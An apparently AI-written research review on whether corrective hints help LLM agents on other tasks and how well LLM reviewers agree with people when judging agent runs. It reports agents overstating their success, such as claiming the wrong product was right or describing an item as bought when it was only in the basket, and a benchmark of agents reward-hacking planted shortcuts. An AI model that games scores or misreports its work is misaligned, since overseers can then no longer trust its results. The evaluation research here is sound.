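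## Does a hint written for one mistake help elsewhere?

A hint takes about 19 minutes to write and check, so it saves work only if it helps in many places. The hint to use the exact times given in Bob's task should help when the agent makes the same mistake in another run. It may also help with a new task of the same kind, such as moving an appointment, and might even help in a new domain, such as booking flights.

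The evidence that a hint helps elsewhere is strongest when the same mistake occurs in other runs. In *Memento No More*, software applied each corrective hint at 2.5 to 7.1 steps on average, and the agents improved after each round. The evidence is more mixed for new tasks and domains.

### New questions and new subjects

Alakuijala and colleagues also ran a version of the ToolQA experiment that tested the agent only on question templates it had not trained on. The trained agent beat DeepSeek-V3 and finished slightly behind GPT-4o, which scored 87.1% with all the hints in its prompt. On familiar templates, the trained agent had scored 97.9% and led GPT-4o by about 5 points.

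The agent did more than 10 points worse on new types of question. Part of the drop came from the questions being harder, since GPT-4o's score also fell by almost 6 points. The untrained Llama with all the hints in its prompt fell further, from 88.4% to 74.7%.

The corrective hints also seem to have helped on other questions. The success rate on new types of question about academic papers rose from 90.8% after the first round to 96.6% after the third, and on Airbnb questions it rose from 89.8% to 96.6%. Some hints cover habits that are useful in almost any task, such as printing a value before relying on it.

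To see how agents handle new domains, the researchers trained them on two of ToolQA's four database subjects and tested them on the other two. The table compares them with an untrained agent whose prompt described the right tools, and with the agent trained on all the subjects.

| Subject tested | Untrained | Trained on two other subjects (average) | Trained on all subjects, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
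| Airbnb | 50.3% | 76.7% | 89.5% |
| Coffee | 85.4% | 87.6% | 97.7% |
| Yelp | 64.4% | 63.8% | 84.7% |
| Flight | 49.4% | 46.1% | 92.2% |

Only Airbnb improved much, by 26.4 points. Alakuijala and colleagues think the agents had learned general skills, such as loading and filtering a database, while flight questions require special knowledge, such as how to read flight identifiers and calculate delays. All four subjects use the same tools, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. The researchers did not train an agent on ToolQA and test it on OfficeBench.

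The wording of a hint matters much less than its subject. When Llama rephrased the initial ToolQA hints, the agent trained on the new versions scored 91.9%, compared with 91.8% for the originals. The experiment did not cover corrective hints.

### Storing hints in the weights or in a library

Context distillation stores hints in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The alternative leaves the model unchanged and keeps the hints as text in a library, which software searches while the agent works.

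Storing hints in the weights keeps prompts short, which makes the agent faster. The trained ToolQA agent finished a task in about 90 seconds, compared with 340 for the untrained Llama with all the hints. Training took almost 20 hours, which the faster runs would make up for after about 285 tasks. A hint library requires no training, so it also works with models whose weights developers can't access. But it lengthens every prompt a little and often needs extra model calls to choose the hints.

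A hint library makes it easier to find out why an agent did something. Each hint can link to the runs it came from, and a log can record which hints the agent saw. Alakuijala and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check which hints a trained model is following. They recommend keeping complete logs of its reasoning and actions.

Bad hints are also easier to remove from a library, because a developer can delete them. If the hints were trained into the weights, the developer has to retrain the model. Restoring a copy saved before the bad hint would also discard every other hint from that round and later ones.

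### Building a library from old runs

*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, called the hinter, writes a library of hints for agents that use websites.

1. **Choosing runs.** Software selects one run, a pair of runs or a larger set. They can be successes, failures or a mixture.
2. **Zooming in.** A model picks out the decisive steps, such as a key choice or a repeated mistake. Software keeps the agent's reasoning and actions from the whole run, but keeps the contents of the web pages only around those steps. A single page can exceed 10,000 tokens, so this cuts the material by 80 to 95%.
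3. **Writing the hint.** The hinter writes one line of advice and a short description of when it applies. Its instructions forbid usernames and other details that belong to a single task.
4. **Retrieving the hint.** When the agent starts a new task, a model searches the library for hints that fit the goal. The agent keeps these in its prompt and chooses a relevant one as it works. A more expensive version searches again before every step.

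In one task, the agent had to select both Bermuda and Saint Lucia from a list. It clicked one and then the other, but the second click deselected the first. The hint was to hold the Control key while clicking, and success on this type of task rose from 60% to 100%. The hint doesn't mention specific countries, so it applies to any list that works this way.

Nekoei and colleagues tested how much the choice of material matters, using GPT-5 as both the agent and the hinter. They ran the tests on MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated web pages, and WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks in ServiceNow's business software. The scores are average rewards, where 1 is complete success.

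| Source of hints | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena-L1 |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| One full run | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| Zoomed comparison of two runs | 0.739 | 0.770 |

The last version changed two things at once, so the table doesn't show whether zooming or comparing runs helped more. There is more direct evidence for zooming from a single WorkArena task, sorting a list of hardware, where the agent succeeded 10% of the time with hints written without zooming and 70% of the time with hints written with zooming.

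The researchers also removed every hint that came from the type of task they were testing. On WorkArena-L1, where a hint about filtering a list may help with sorting one, the agents still did clearly better than without hints. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Nekoei and colleagues did not test hints from one benchmark on another, because they expect each hint to be specific to one piece of software.

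On WorkArena-L1, a GPT-5-mini agent scored 0.61 without hints, 0.66 with hints written by people and 0.68 with the library of model-written hints. The weaker GPT-5-nano scored 0.41, 0.43 and 0.48. But the human hints covered only 16 goals, which the researchers had chosen because automated hints failed there, while the library had about 165 hints covering 33 types of task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model wrote better hints. For GPT-5-mini, the human hints achieved most of the same gain while covering much less.

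### Pairing a success with a failure

Unlike JEF-Hinter, which can learn from failures alone, the earlier system *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares a successful and a failed run of the same task to find the first step at which they differ. A model then describes the situation at that point and writes a guideline for it. One guideline explains which link to click on Reddit's main page to find a particular forum.

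Comparing the two runs points directly to an action that may have decided the result. But if the agent has never succeeded at a task, AutoGuide has no pair to compare and writes nothing, even though the agent may need help most there. Nekoei and colleagues' version of AutoGuide wrote guidelines for 28 MiniWoB++ tasks from a GPT-5-mini agent's runs, whereas JEF-Hinter wrote hints for 125. The agent probably always completed some of the tasks without guidelines, so those needed no hints.

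AutoGuide also provides some evidence that guidelines can transfer between websites. Fu and colleagues used guidelines from WebShop on 98 shopping tasks in WebArena, which has different pages and actions. The success rate rose from 10.2% to 20.4%, or by about ten tasks. GPT-4 Turbo first adapted the guidelines to the new site, so the result doesn't show that they would have worked unchanged.

### An older form of reusable advice

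Researchers studied reusable advice before language-model agents existed. In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer advises a program while it learns, but the program traditionally discards each piece of advice after using it once. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had the program keep the advice and reuse it when the same situation recurred.

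The researchers used Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Torrey and Taylor also used. A trainer who was always available and always right gave advice 54,083 times when the program forgot it and 253 times when the program kept it. They then let the trainer give general rules, each with a condition, such as "if the car is moving right, accelerate right". This reduced the number of interactions from 254 to 2, and the program learned about as well. In a simulated driving task, rules reduced interactions from 232 to 2.

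These savings are much larger than a developer of language-model agents could expect, partly because two rules are enough to solve Mountain Car. The trainers were also simulated and never repeated advice that the program had kept. Since the program distinguished only 400 situations, the number of interactions could not grow large. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long a person would take to think of a rule.

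In experiments where the trainer was right about 95% of the time, a program that always followed its stored advice learned quickly at first but later got stuck as wrong advice accumulated. The researchers fixed this by having the program follow stored advice 80% of the time at first, and then less and less often, so it could keep the useful advice and learn to ignore the rest.

Advice is harder to reuse when situations never repeat exactly. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) describes a program that applies old advice to similar situations. How well the program learned depended heavily on how accurately it identified those situations. A hint library has the same problem when it searches for advice on a new task.

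### How stored hints cause harm

A sound hint can mislead an agent in a situation where it doesn't apply. Fu and colleagues compared AutoGuide with ExpeL, a method that shows the agent all its guidelines at every step. In one household task, the ExpeL agent failed after following a guideline about an item's number and location that did not apply. On ALFWorld, ExpeL succeeded 59.0% of the time and AutoGuide 79.1%. The two methods also write their guidelines differently, so irrelevant advice may not explain the whole gap.

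The effect also depends on the agent. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested ExpeL with newer models. On ALFWorld, ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Hints can conflict with other advice too. In Reflexion, an agent gets written feedback on its failed attempts before trying again. In tests by Fu and colleagues, agents succeeded on 51% of WebShop tasks with Reflexion alone, but on only 42% when they also had ExpeL's guidelines. The researchers suggest that the guidelines contradicted the feedback. Adding guidelines can also stop helping, even when they are relevant. AutoGuide reached 47% on WebShop with up to three guidelines per step and 43% with up to five, although the difference is small.

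The most serious problem is that stored errors can spread. An agent that copies a bad example produces another bad run, which goes into memory and misleads it again. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path and the third identified attacks on a computer network. Their memories held complete past attempts rather than hints.

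| What the memory keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts an LLM reviewer accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agree with a known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Keeping every memory was worse than using none, especially for the first two agents, but the same kind of memory helped when it was strictly selected. The strict check stands in for a careful human reviewer, so the last two rows suggest how much a weak LLM reviewer can hurt performance.

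Wang and colleagues describe a similar loop for written rules. A bad rule leads to a bad run, and a model that later draws lessons from that run writes the bad rule again. The study compared agents that stored their guidance for later tasks with agents that used it once and discarded it.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
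| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing guidance did worse in all four cases, but the experiment doesn't prove that the loop was responsible. Rules that descended from apparently harmful ones were usually more likely to seem harmful too, but this could also happen if both came from difficult tasks. In the wider experiment, agents that retrieved stored rules still averaged 49.0%, versus 40.6% for agents with no memory. Models wrote all of these rules and no person checked them, so hints that people have tested may be safer to keep.

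### Limiting, deleting and rewriting hints

The simplest remedy is to state when a hint applies. In a test on WebShop, Fu and colleagues' agent succeeded 30% of the time without help. Adding a description of its current situation raised this to 36%, adding guidelines without such descriptions raised it to 37%, and adding both raised it to 46%. The mistake filters in *Memento No More* similarly limit hints during training.

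Conditions can also resolve conflicts. When a trainer disagrees with an existing rule, Bignold and colleagues' software shows the case that led to the rule next to the current case. The trainer names a difference between the two, and the software uses it as the condition for a new rule. The trainer doesn't need to know the other rules, and the program always gets a single recommendation. None of these studies tested this procedure with hints for language-model agents.

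Deleting memories works if the developer can tell which ones are harmful. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that agents had used several times with poor results. When results were checked against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When an LLM reviewer judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the reviewer's mistakes removed good examples.

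Memories can also go out of date. Xiong and colleagues sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group after another. With strict selection and deletion of memories, performance generally stayed close to its level without these shifts between groups. This tests whether agents can cope with new kinds of task, but not with a software update that makes old advice wrong.

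Deleting a rule doesn't undo its effect on earlier runs, and those runs may lead a model to write the rule again. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the runs and their outcomes but write new guidance for each task. Their system can also skip the guidance and show the agent the old runs directly. Across three models and three benchmarks, it averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for agents that only looked up old runs. Human authors couldn't practically write new hints for every task.

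People can still write the first version of the guidance and let a model revise it. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) started with the ToolQA and OfficeBench guidance from *Memento No More* and had another model revise it using runs that had failed despite the guidance. They then trained the revised guidance into three newer and smaller models. The best version of Qwen3-14B scored 85.2% on ToolQA, up from 19.8%, and 77.5% on OfficeBench, up from 7.8%. Guidance written for one model can therefore help others, though Gao and colleagues did not measure how much the revision contributed.

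Their experiment also supports correcting agents at the points where they go wrong. Training usually worked best when the student produced the earlier steps and the teacher, with the guidance in its prompt, wrote the whole next action. *Memento No More* trains on corrected steps in this way. Results were worst when the student also wrote the next action and the teacher only judged it token by token. The teacher often couldn't suggest a good continuation once the student had started a bad action.

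### Measuring what each hint contributes

Most of these experiments test a whole set of hints, so they don't show how widely any one hint helps. Researchers could find out by removing one hint at a time and repeating the same tasks, including tasks with the original mistake, new tasks in the same software and tasks in different software. For each hint, they would count the runs that succeeded only with it and the runs that succeeded only without it. Repeating the test after a software update would show which hints had gone out of date.

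A fair comparison would have people and models write hints from the same failed runs, without selecting cases where one side had already failed. If human hints fixed more runs on new tasks than model hints did, and caused fewer to fail, they could be worth the 19 minutes they take even when the original mistake was rare. If most hints helped only with the original mistake, people should write them only for mistakes that recur often.

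## How closely do LLM reviewers agree with people?

The best LLM reviewers now agree with people about nine times out of ten on whether a run succeeded. They agree less often on finer questions, such as whether a particular step brought the agent closer to its goal. These figures come from finished runs by agents that had not trained against the reviewer, so the agents had no chance to learn what it wrongly accepts.

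Narrow questions are easier to answer. Alakuijala and colleagues wrote filters that each looked for one named mistake, and the filters' error rates were mostly below 1%. A reviewer of a whole run has to notice any mistake that matters, including kinds that nobody described in advance.

### Did the run succeed?

For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 web runs by four agents. The tasks ranged from online shopping to scheduling work in business software. The experts recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating the same actions. When a second expert labelled some of the runs, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

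The researchers then tested 12 LLM reviewers and calculated the precision and recall of each. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the reviewer accepted. No reviewer had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures.

| Judge of success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLM reviewer with the highest precision (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
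| The benchmarks' own outcome checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |

The outcome checkers accepted fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successful runs. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The checker required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent's answer that gave the name in a full sentence. About one in seven of the runs that these checkers rejected had actually succeeded, by a rough calculation from the published success rates.

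Some of the LLM reviewers' mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the reviewer accepted that. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the reviewer described it as purchased.

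Newer reviewers agree with people more often, at least on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by four agents across 59 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run independently, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label. The researchers tested six ways of prompting a reviewer, each with five models. The reviewers matched the final labels in 76.4% to 90.9% of cases.

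The best score is above 88.4%, but this doesn't mean the reviewer is better than a person. A label that several people have discussed is more reliable than one person's first opinion. A single annotator would probably also match the final labels more often than they match another annotator.

A simple prompt worked as well as elaborate ones. It gave the reviewer the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, and asked for a balanced verdict. It was significantly more accurate than methods from earlier research in 15 of 25 comparisons, and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for the closest competing method. Showing the reviewer 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, because a task can be complete well before the run ends. Among the stronger methods, the model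 mattered more than the prompt.

Precision is also much higher than in AgentRewardBench, at 88.3% for GPT-5-mini with the simple prompt, partly because a smaller share of the runs failed. More than half of the phone runs succeeded, compared with roughly a quarter of the web runs, so the reviewer had fewer chances to accept a failure. GPT-5-mini accepted 95% of the successful phone runs. The published figures imply that it also accepted about 14% of the failed ones, while GPT-4o accepted about 13% of the failed web runs. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the newer reviewers are better mainly at recognising success.

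Different models also made opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five earlier methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails, often because the reviewer relied too much on the final screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were false passes. Qwen tended to accept half-finished work and overlook conditions, such as a request for the *nearest* car park.

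Developers can make reviews stricter by requiring several methods to pass a run. When the researchers accepted a run only if at least three of the six methods passed it, precision was 90.0% and recall 93.3%. Requiring five passes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. Verdicts also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated the simple review three times on 100 runs, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on six of them and Gemini 3 Flash on four.

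### Why raw agreement can mislead

Suppose a person and an LLM reviewer each judge the same 100 calendar runs, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 88% of the runs (84 passes and 4 fails), but the reviewer passes 6 of the 10 runs that the person fails.

Agreement is high because both of them pass nearly everything. If they had handed out their verdicts at random, both would still have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the runs and failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they improve on this:

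κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With observed agreement of 88% and chance agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each reviewer had passed half the runs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76.

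Kappa is a fairer measure than raw agreement when most runs pass or most fail. But it doesn't distinguish false passes from false fails, so developers who care more about one kind of error need to look at the two rates separately.

LLM reviewers can agree very closely with people if someone splits success into narrow criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether phone agents follow a user's preferences, and its reviewer checks a list of specific requirements. On 100 runs, the reviewer agreed with a human annotator on 97.0% of tasks (kappa 0.94). Only one person labelled each run, so it isn't clear how closely two people would have agreed.

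### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier writes such a list of criteria for each task. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built it on four principles:

1. The criteria are specific and do not overlap. The verifier writes them from the task alone, before it reads the run, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did.
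2. The verifier scores the agent's work separately from the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page earns full marks for its work, even though the user has no product.
3. Only mistakes that the agent could have avoided lower the score for its work. Choosing the wrong product counts against the agent, but an item being out of stock does not. One early mistake does not cost points again at every later step.
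4. No screenshot is ignored. The verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then studies the most relevant few for that criterion.

The verifier scores the run first from the agent's actions and then again from the screenshots, trusting the screenshots over anything the agent claimed. It searches separately for side effects, because no one can list in advance everything that might go wrong. In Bob's case, this search could find that the agent had deleted his lunch. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

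The researchers tested it on two sets of web runs, 140 labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase. The table shows results for the Browserbase set, with false passes as a share of failed runs and false fails as a share of successful ones. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier reviewers.

| Reviewer | Model | Kappa | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
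| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

On the first set, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.64 and passed only 1% of the failed runs. The 1% is uncertain because the set contained only about 60 failed runs, and a reviewer that passes 5% of failures would pass at most one of 60 about a fifth of the time. The researchers also used this set to develop the verifier, so the 8% from the other set is probably a better estimate.

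Even an 8% false positive rate can matter when success is rare. The published figures imply that only about 17% of the Browserbase runs succeeded, so a reviewer that rejected every run would have been about 83% accurate, compared with 88% for the verifier. Because most runs failed, over a third of the runs that the verifier accepted were false passes.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Kappa between the human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57, slightly below the verifier's 0.58. But the 0.58 measures agreement with the annotators' combined verdict, which is easier to match than one person's opinion. In another analysis, the verifier's kappa with the judgements annotators made before seeing its reasoning was only 0.39. The researchers don't explain the gap, but the lower figure may come from comparing the verifier with individual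 annotators.

After the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, that kappa rose to 0.63. They changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier pointed out a mistake they had missed. This suggests some of its apparent false fails were human errors, although the annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. People's standards also differ. Rosset and colleagues re-read 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled as successes and considered 8 of them failures.

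MobileJudgeBench also found that a complicated procedure isn't enough. WebJudge did worse there than a simple prompt, which did as well as any method tested. This result seems to contradict the gains from the Universal Verifier's elaborate design, but neither study compared the Universal Verifier with the simple prompt, so we don't know how much its design adds to what a strong model can do with a good selection of screenshots.

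The design also took an expert three weeks and 32 rounds of improvement, which produced about 2,000 lines of prompts. An AI research agent that started without those prompts reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day. When it started from the expert's best version, the agent improved on it.

### Reviewers that gather their own evidence

A reviewer that sees only screenshots can't tell whether the agent saved a file. Giving the reviewer tools lets it check. To confirm that the agent created Bob's meeting, it could open his calendar and look for the event instead of relying on the message "Event created".

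Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this on 516 runs from 155 tasks, which involved web research, files and databases, and office software. For the files, databases and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the state it had left behind. The reviewer could then inspect files, query the database or use the software itself. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

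F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Access to tools raised F1 by an average of 0.13, to 0.72, a large gain that still leaves many errors. The reviewers with tools were GPT-5-mini on a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers chose them partly to save money, so stronger models might do better.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of giving no verdict. The reviewer first explores the application to learn where it stores its data, then lists what the task requires and checks each requirement by reading the screen, files or database records. The agent's own statement that it has finished never counts as proof. One stored record is enough to confirm a requirement, but the reviewer needs two separate checks to reject one. It passes the run if it has confirmed every requirement, fails it if it has rejected any, and otherwise gives no verdict.

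The researchers compared it with a reviewer that also used Gemini 3 Flash but judged the run in a single look. Abstentions count as fails in the false-pass rates and overall accuracy.

| | Android phones | Desktop computers | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single look: accuracy | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Single look: false passes | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| VeriCUA: accuracy | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
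| VeriCUA: false passes | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| VeriCUA: runs decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| VeriCUA: accuracy on decided runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA at least halved the false passes in all three settings. It also abstained on the runs it could not judge well, which left 18% to 30% of runs for someone else to decide.

However, the correct answers in this experiment came from the benchmarks' own checkers, not from people. Those checkers also read stored data, so they and VeriCUA might overlook the same things. Another comparison used human labels on recorded runs, where VeriCUA had no access to the machine. VeriCUA matched the human labels 87.2% of the time overall but only 70.4% of the time on the hard cases, compared with 82.2% and 57.4% for the single-look reviewer. When VeriCUA can't inspect the machine and the recording doesn't settle the question, it uses a single look instead.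 Developers who train agents on live websites will often be in this position, because they can't read the site's database.

### What did each step do?

A verdict on the whole run is enough for reinforcement learning, but correcting an agent requires finding the faulty step. The best evidence on this comes from OSWorld-Pro, where people labelled every step of long desktop runs. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models answer the same four questions about each step. To estimate human performance, they compared labels two people had made independently.

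The metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a reviewer can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The table shows results for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with maximum reasoning.

| Question | Best reviewer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress on it? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
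| Did the step complete it? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average for a step | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Subgoals with the right final status, % | 94.1 | 95.6 |

The reviewer was almost as good as a person at telling which subgoals the agent had completed by the end. It was much worse at judging whether a subgoal was possible and whether a step had helped. The real gaps may be larger, because the researchers scored each answer only when the reviewer had answered the previous question correctly.

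Wang and colleagues suggest that the questions about feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option can seem to be missing until someone finds it, and people may disagree about whether code that adds a feature but also introduces a bug counts as progress. But kappa between the two people was 0.85 for feasibility and 0.87 for progress, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap.

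The reviewer was also too optimistic, judging the subgoal infeasible in only 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. Reasoning made this worse, since the same model judged 9.7% infeasible when it did not reason. Such a reviewer could attribute a failure to the agent when the subgoal was impossible, and a hint based on that diagnosis would not help.

Low cost is the strongest argument for using the reviewer anyway. Reviewing all 305 tasks cost between $9.53 and $249.60, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. People spent more than 5,000 hours on the same tasks, so even the most expensive reviewer cost about 5 cents per hour of human work. The smallest model, set to maximum reasoning, cost $15.45 and got 91.2% of the subgoals right, although its average for a step was only 75.7.

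Other studies also found lower agreement on questions about how an agent worked. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents tried to explain what parts of a neural network do. Kappa between LLM reviewers and people was 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of the final answer, but 0.48 on whether the agent's plan for testing its explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other on that question. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports kappas as low as 0.11 when a model and a person labelled the kind of work in each step, such as planning or reasoning. That figure is very uncertain because one person labelled only 56 steps.

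LLM reviewers can also be poor at spotting side effects. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to look for them, no more than about 7% of its alarms were correct. Side effects were rare, so false alarms far outnumbered real cases. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, but its verdicts on success were far more accurate, which shows why developers should measure a reviewer's accuracy on each question separately.

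### Shared blind spots

Developers sometimes check one LLM reviewer against another, which is cheaper than asking people. The two may agree because both are right, or because they make the same mistakes.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that improved the score on a public test but not on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs involved reward hacking. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

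Agreement was weaker on one of the three tasks than it was overall. In that task the correct answers were coin flips, so an honest agent could not do better than 50% except by luck. The reviewers agreed on 86.4% of the runs. But Claude flagged only 11.7% of them and GPT-5.4 only 21.0%, so they would have agreed on just over 70% by chance, and kappa was 0.52. The researchers found that the two models used different thresholds for separating luck from cheating.

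People also labelled 31 runs, which the researchers had chosen mainly because they were difficult. In 23 of these, the person reached a clear verdict and the two LLM reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers' verdict matched the person's in only 18 of the 23 (78%), so reviewers from two different companies can agree and still be wrong by human standards. The 78% figure is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary runs, and even for similarly difficult ones, a sample this small is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 58% to 90%. A third reviewer, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of all the runs and with Claude on 93.5%, but this is little reassurance if all three tend to make the same mistakes.

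Larger studies of shared mistakes mostly use short texts, not agent runs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be 0 and nine models would count as nine independent votes. The actual correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

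All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Many of the questions were ambiguous enough that people disagreed on them too, so models might share fewer errors when judging agent runs with clear results.

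Choosing reviewers from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that reviewers' errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM reviewers with a cheaper kind of automatic grader and found that the LLMs also made nearly all of the mistakes that one such grader made with confidence. Possible reasons include similar training and reading the criteria too literally, but the data were not enough to distinguish between them.

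A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models' answers. Each model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

This suggests that a reviewer might be lenient towards agents from its own model family. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested for this in MobileJudgeBench, where two of the reviewing models came from the same families as some of the agents. Some reviewers are more lenient with every agent, and some agents' failures are harder to spot, so the researchers adjusted the false-pass rates for both. They found no sign of favouritism. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference, and Qwen accepted failed runs from its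 own family 8.8 percentage points less often than expected. Prasad and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude and GPT-5.4 and found no significant effect.

The multiple-choice result need not conflict with these, because a model that marks a question without an answer key has only its own knowledge to go on, whereas a reviewer of a phone run has screenshots of what happened. Both tests covered only two reviewers, so other pairs might behave differently. Even without favouritism, a reviewer can share mistakes with every agent it judges. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared reviewers with people on 128 phone runs and found that using a larger reviewer, or one from the agent's own family, did not raise agreement.

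### One set of runs for every reviewer

The published figures are hard to compare because each study used its own tasks, agents and labels. A more conclusive test would give all the leading LLM reviewers, including those that inspect the environment, the same random sample of new runs that none of their developers had seen. Three people would label each run independently, with access to the files and records the agent left behind.

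To compare LLM reviewers fairly with people, the researchers would set one person's labels aside and treat that person as another reviewer. They would then measure how closely this person and each LLM reviewer agree with the labels that the other two people settled on after discussion. Human-level agreement would mean matching those labels as closely as this person does.

The sample would need to contain many failures. A reviewer would have to reject about 300 failed runs without a mistake before the researchers could say with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 1% of them. The researchers should report false passes and false fails separately for success, side effects and the location of the faulty step, and say how often each reviewer abstained.

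Developers should also count the runs that several reviewers misjudged the same way. They could use disagreements between reviewers to find the runs that people need to read if the reviewers mostly misjudged different runs. But if most reviewers misjudged the same runs, people would have to look for false passes among the runs on which every reviewer agreed.

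## What does an agent learn from a reviewer that makes mistakes?

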